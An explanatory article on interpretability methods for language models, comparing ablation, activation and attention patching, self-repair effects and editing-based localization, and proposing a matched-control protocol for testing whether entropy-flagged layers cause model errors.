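Ablation can make a useful head look harmful. The model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits, and removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no later layers after it, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the right word's logit $z$ as

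$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the rescaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose $z$ is 12, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.05. Removing the head raises the logit by 0.6 − 0.525 = 0.075, although the head was helping. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda found that, among the tokens where the head contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 on all of them under zero ablation and on about 91% under resample ablation.

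If removing a flagged head turns a wrong answer into a right one, the head's output was necessary for that error, given how the rest of the model reacted to the removal. Turning right answers wrong shows only that the head was necessary for those answers, not that it caused the error. An answer that stays wrong is harder to interpret, because another head may have taken over.

A more specific ablation can test claims about entropy. It keeps a head's values but replaces its attention weights with equal ones, so that the $i$-th token gives each available token a weight of $1/i$. This raises the head's entropy to its maximum. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this to random groups of heads in a study of how models recover from corrupted text. If diffuse attention in layer 20 causes hallucinations, applying this ablation to layer 20 while the model generates captions it otherwise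 gets right should produce some hallucinations.

### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching needs two inputs, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Ideally they differ in a single respect, such as a typo. To test layer 20's attention block:

1. Run the model on the clean question and save the block's output.
2. Run it on the question with the typo and record the wrong answer.
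3. Run the typo question again, but overwrite the block's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the right answer's lead returns.

A common measure, used in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), is the share of the lost margin that the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{wrong}}}{m_{\text{right}} - m_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $m$ is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. If the margin is 3 in the clean run, −1 with the typo and 1 after patching, $R$ is 0.5 and the answer is right again. *Deneb-Vritra* also reports a cheap check on the experiment's code: patching a layer with its own activity should change nothing, and it didn't.

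The reverse experiment saves activity from the typo run and inserts it into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two directions test different claims. Inserting clean activity into the typo run shows whether that activity is sufficient to restore the right answer, while inserting typo activity into the clean run shows whether the activity it replaces was necessary to maintain the right answer.

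Suppose a typo disrupts two heads, A and B.

| How the model uses the heads | Restore A alone in the wrong run | Corrupt A alone in the right run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Still wrong | Becomes wrong |
| Either one is enough | Becomes right | Still right |

A researcher who used only one direction would miss head A in one of these two cases. The two directions can also give different results in practice. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for data tables, ablating one of the heads had the largest effect at layer 0, while restoring the same-numbered head had the largest effect at layer 6.

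A layer's restoration score does not measure what share of the error that layer caused. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied cases where misleading labels in the prompt's examples determined Pythia-1B's answers. Patching a single attention layer from a run with correct labels recovered 47.8% of the effect at layer 7, 42.4% at layer 11 and 25.9% at layer 10. These scores add up to 116%, so the layers must overlap in what they restore.

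For some errors, patching any single layer is not enough to restore the correct answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and patched the models where the rewording caused failures. Patching recovered 71.7% of these failures in Llama-3-8B, 5.0% in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

A patch can also succeed at a later layer than the one where the error began. Layer 20's output in the clean run reflects the correct computation in layers 1 to 19, so copying it into the faulty run can repair an error that began in layer 8. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore describes activation patching as a way to find where a signal takes effect, and looks for the signal's source in the weights.

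The choice of inputs also limits what patching can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the prompt would instead find where the model represents the language. When a model describes a table that isn't in a photograph, the researcher has to find a slightly altered photograph that the model describes correctly, and the alteration determines which components the patch can reveal.

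### Restoring only where a layer attends

Attention entropy and attention mass describe where heads attend, so the most direct test of them changes only that. The researcher saves layer 20's attention weights from the correct run. In the wrong run, the layer computes its values as usual but combines them using the saved weights:

$$\text{output} = A^{\text{right}}\,V^{\text{wrong}}\,W_O$$

Token positions have to match between the two runs. If the answer becomes right, changing where the layer attended was enough to fix the error, and the information it needed was already available in the run that produced the wrong answer.

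Patching a head's whole output can give a very different result from patching only its attention weights. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) compared the two methods on 256 pairs of questions in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Copying the outputs of 16 heads reproduced the other run's answer in 240 cases, while copying only their attention weights never did. In 182 cases, copying the weights produced a third answer, the one expected if the heads attended to the same positions as in the other run but retrieved the current question's content. A matched control patch left the original answer unchanged in 251 cases. Output patching can therefore succeed because it copies in the answer, even if the heads were already attending to the right tokens.

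Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, applied attention patching to a well-known mistake, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made this mistake when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but not when it had a simpler one. In layer 10, format tokens accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in the question-and-answer format and 59.4% in the simpler one. Setting the share to values between 40% and 60% did not fix the mistake, even though the difference had looked like a cause. Transplanting layer 10's whole attention pattern from the simpler format did fix it, and the reverse transplant produced the mistake in the simpler format.

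So layer 10 was the right place to intervene, but the conspicuous difference in attention mass was a symptom of the error, not the cause. The evidence for this is thin. Each transplant worked in all 1,000 trials, but the trials repeated one comparison with randomness switched off, so they are close to a single observation. Of the five number pairs tested, only one other showed the mistake, and the transplant failed on it. The paper also describes the intervention sometimes as copying attention patterns and sometimes as copying attention outputs, and the Ouro results show that these can have different effects.

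### Why an abnormal layer may not be the cause

A layer can behave abnormally because an earlier layer passed it bad information. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) offers a way to test this by replaying and freezing attention patterns. In the caption with the nonexistent dining table, for example, correcting layer 8 might remove the word "table" and also return layer 20's attention to normal.

- To replay, the researcher records layer 20's attention weights after the correction and inserts them into a run where layer 8 is still faulty.
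- To freeze, the researcher corrects layer 8 but holds layer 20's weights at their abnormal values.

If replaying fixes the caption and freezing prevents the fix, the error began at or before layer 8 and acted through layer 20's attention. If replaying still fixes the caption despite the freezing, layer 20's abnormal attention was a by-product. The paper applied both tests to models that change their answers after reading persuasive text. It concludes that the attention patterns of a few late "decision" heads carry the upstream effects, so those heads were causally important even though the change started before them.

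The residual stream can also carry damage past a flagged layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In cases where the model obeyed, replacing the stream at layer 27 with the stream from a run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Patching any single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The stream had accumulated an effect that no single layer's attention accounted for at that position.

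Self-repair complicates ablation in particular. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. In their examples, when they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more. Feed-forward blocks that normally lowered the logit of the model's top-ranked word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

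Suppose a wrong word leads by 1 logit and a head contributes 2 logits to it. Without compensation, removing the head would put the wrong word 1 logit behind. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the word still leads by 0.4, and the experiment seems to clear the head that contributed most to the error. (McGrath and colleagues used statements that the model completed correctly, so the size of the effect on wrong words could differ.)

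Later work found that the effect was more widespread but less regular. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. Compensation was usually incomplete, and perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step alone. The amount varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution, so no fixed correction factor can convert an ablation result into a head's normal importance.

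Layers also counteract each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly reverse the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between them. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next adjusted its correction. A layer that writes something unusual may therefore be cancelling the previous layer's mistake, in which case ablating it would make the model's output worse. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, so ablation results from them may not carry over to other families.

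### Why a successful correction is weak evidence

Ablation can miss a cause, so another test is to change the flagged location and see whether that fixes the error. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this test is reliable, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer completed the sentence correctly. They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would output a chosen falsehood instead.

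Tracing did not predict which edits succeeded, as it should if facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful where tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of −0.13).

A ceiling effect probably contributes to these figures. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained, even when the editing task closely resembled the tracing experiment.

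In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where a run carries factual information, while editing shows where a change can override that information, which may be possible at many layers. They therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. On this reading, the result of an edit can't confirm or refute a location.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA. In an apparently well-controlled comparison, steering these heads with the fixed vectors of Inference-Time Intervention made answers more truthful than steering random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

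They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the advantage disappeared. Random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, which did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random were also as effective, and none of the five had stood out as a good predictor of truthfulness. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located.

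That conclusion is strongest for trained edits, which can produce the right answer through a new computation instead of repairing the original one. A fixed correction is less able to do this, so comparing it with the same correction at random locations is more informative, but D-LEAF's evaluation doesn't include that comparison. The Alpaca results also show that the comparison can be misleading. If the correction suits the flagged heads better than the random ones, it will work better on the flagged heads even if they didn't cause the error.

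### Do the components that change most do the damage?

Few studies measure a change in attention and then test the same heads by ablation. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, by emilyzfliu, does both in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The study corrupted input text by replacing random tokens, replacing random characters, or shuffling tokens within a stretch of text. For each head, it fitted a regression line to estimate how quickly attention entropy rose or fell as the corruption increased. It then ablated the heads with the steepest slopes, one at a time, and measured whether the output for the corrupted text moved closer to the output for the clean text.

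The results depended on the type of corruption:

- With replaced tokens, none of the selected heads had more than a very small effect.
- With replaced characters, removing either of two heads in the last layer brought the output substantially closer to normal.
- With shuffled tokens, removing most of the selected heads made the output worse, and two of them passed the study's threshold for heads that compensate for the damage.

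The heads with large changes in entropy thus included some that spread damage, some that limited it and some that hardly mattered, so repairing all of them would have been a mistake. However, emilyzfliu tested only a few heads and describes no random ones for comparison, so the study can't show whether choosing heads by a steep entropy slope works better than choosing them at random. The threshold for a meaningful effect was also low, at 0.15% of the output difference.

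Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, ran a larger test on whole layers. They gave five language models maths problems containing typos, scanning errors and similar noise, and mapped three quantities by layer:

- **Sensitivity:** how far the layer's hidden state moved, measured as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the clean run.
- **Causality:** how many failed answers became correct when the researchers restored the layer's clean hidden state.
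- **Repair:** how much accuracy on noisy problems changed after they trained small LoRA add-ons in a window of about five layers.

The three maps peaked at different layers. The researchers trusted the patching results only if restoring all layers at once recovered at least 80% of the failures. Two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, met this threshold. In both, restoration tended to help less at layers where the hidden states moved more, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Patching worked best in roughly the first eight layers, while in Phi-3.5 the hidden states of failed and successful answers separated most clearly in layers 28 to 32.

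These correlations are less precise than they look, because neighbouring layers have similar values. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent points. Any two curves that mostly rise or fall with depth will correlate strongly, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The sign of the Phi-3.5 correlation is also puzzling, because the paper describes both the divergence and the benefit of patching as large in that model's early layers. The study measured hidden states, not attention entropy, so its results apply to entropy only by analogy.

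The repair results are easier to assess. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on noisy problems for the three models whose results the team considered interpretable. The layer ranges are approximate.

| Layers with add-ons | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Early middle | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
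| Middle | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Late middle | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Deepest | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to "cascade disruption," in which an add-on in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, including on problems the model already handled well. Their measurements on clean problems support this, since early add-ons disturbed the later layers most.

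The abstract overstates the finding by calling the layers that diagnostics flag the worst places for a repair. In Phi-3.5, the early layers that patching identified were among the less harmful places. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst window was one that a separate rule based on the model's weights and gradients had predicted would be the best. In Llama-3-8B, the worst window overlapped with the layers that patching identified, but hidden states moved furthest in the deepest layers, where the add-ons helped most. The safer conclusion is that none of the three maps can replace another.

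### A protocol for a 32-layer model

Suppose an entropy measure flags layers 11, 14, 18 and 21 of a 32-layer model, and someone wants to correct the attention in those layers. A fair test must separate the benefit of correcting these particular layers from the benefit of correcting any four layers.

Researchers should choose the layers and the strength of the correction on one set of examples and test them on another, keeping related questions or photographs in the same set. They should also fix the scoring rules and output length beforehand, because these can reverse a result. Labiosa and colleagues measured a gain of 7.3 points that became a loss of 3.5 when they allowed longer answers, because their earlier setup had scored unfinished reasoning as empty.

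**The random layers should be at similar depths to the flagged layers,** because depth itself has a large effect. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to layers beyond about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect on its language. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed a 40-layer model one layer at a time, and picture-naming accuracy ranged from 20.2% for the first layer to 71.9% for the last. Two of the four flagged layers here are in layers 9–16 and two are in layers 17–24. Each matched set should therefore contain two of the six other layers in each range, which allows 15 × 15 = 225 sets. The test should use 99 of these, drawn at random, and another 99 random sets of four from all 28 unflagged layers.

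A fair comparison corrects the same number of heads in every set of layers and tunes the correction strength for each set separately, so that the correction doesn't favour the flagged layers. If the method flags different layers at each word, the comparison should also draw new random layers at each word.

The test should include answers the model originally got right as well as its errors. The all-layer add-ons above also lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points, which a test on errors alone would have missed.

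The following numbers are invented. Without correction, the model answers 600 of 1,000 test questions correctly.

| Layers corrected | Errors recovered, of 400 | Correct answers lost, of 600 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60.0% |
| The four flagged layers | 92 | 30 | 66.2% |
| Four random layers at matched depths, average | 90 | 31 | 65.9% |
| Four random layers at any depth, average | 58 | 35 | 62.3% |

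The correction clearly works. It fixed 92 answers and broke 30, a split more than five standard deviations from what we would expect if it were equally likely to do either. A paper that compared only the first two rows could report a 6.2-point gain and credit the entropy measure with finding the faulty layers.

Now suppose that 40 of the 99 matched sets do at least as well as the flagged one. Counting the flagged set itself, the p-value is (40 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.41, so there is no evidence that these four layers are better than their neighbours. If only 3 of the 99 unrestricted sets do as well, the p-value for that comparison is 0.04, but this would show only that corrections work better in the middle of the network. A rule to correct any four layers between 9 and 24 would do just as well as the entropy measure.

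The full comparison requires about 200,000 generated answers. Using 19 random sets of each kind instead of 99 reduces this to about 40,000 but raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.05.

If the flagged layers did beat the matched sets, they would be good places to intervene, but the errors might still begin elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several kinds of evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. For an error, the behaviour is the wrong answer, so inserting the flagged layers' abnormal attention into correct runs should produce it, and removing that attention from wrong runs should prevent it. Replaying and freezing attention would then test whether an earlier layer is responsible. Running the whole procedure on a copy of the model with a fault inserted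 in a known layer would also be a useful check, because if the procedure can't find that layer, it is unlikely to find an unknown one.
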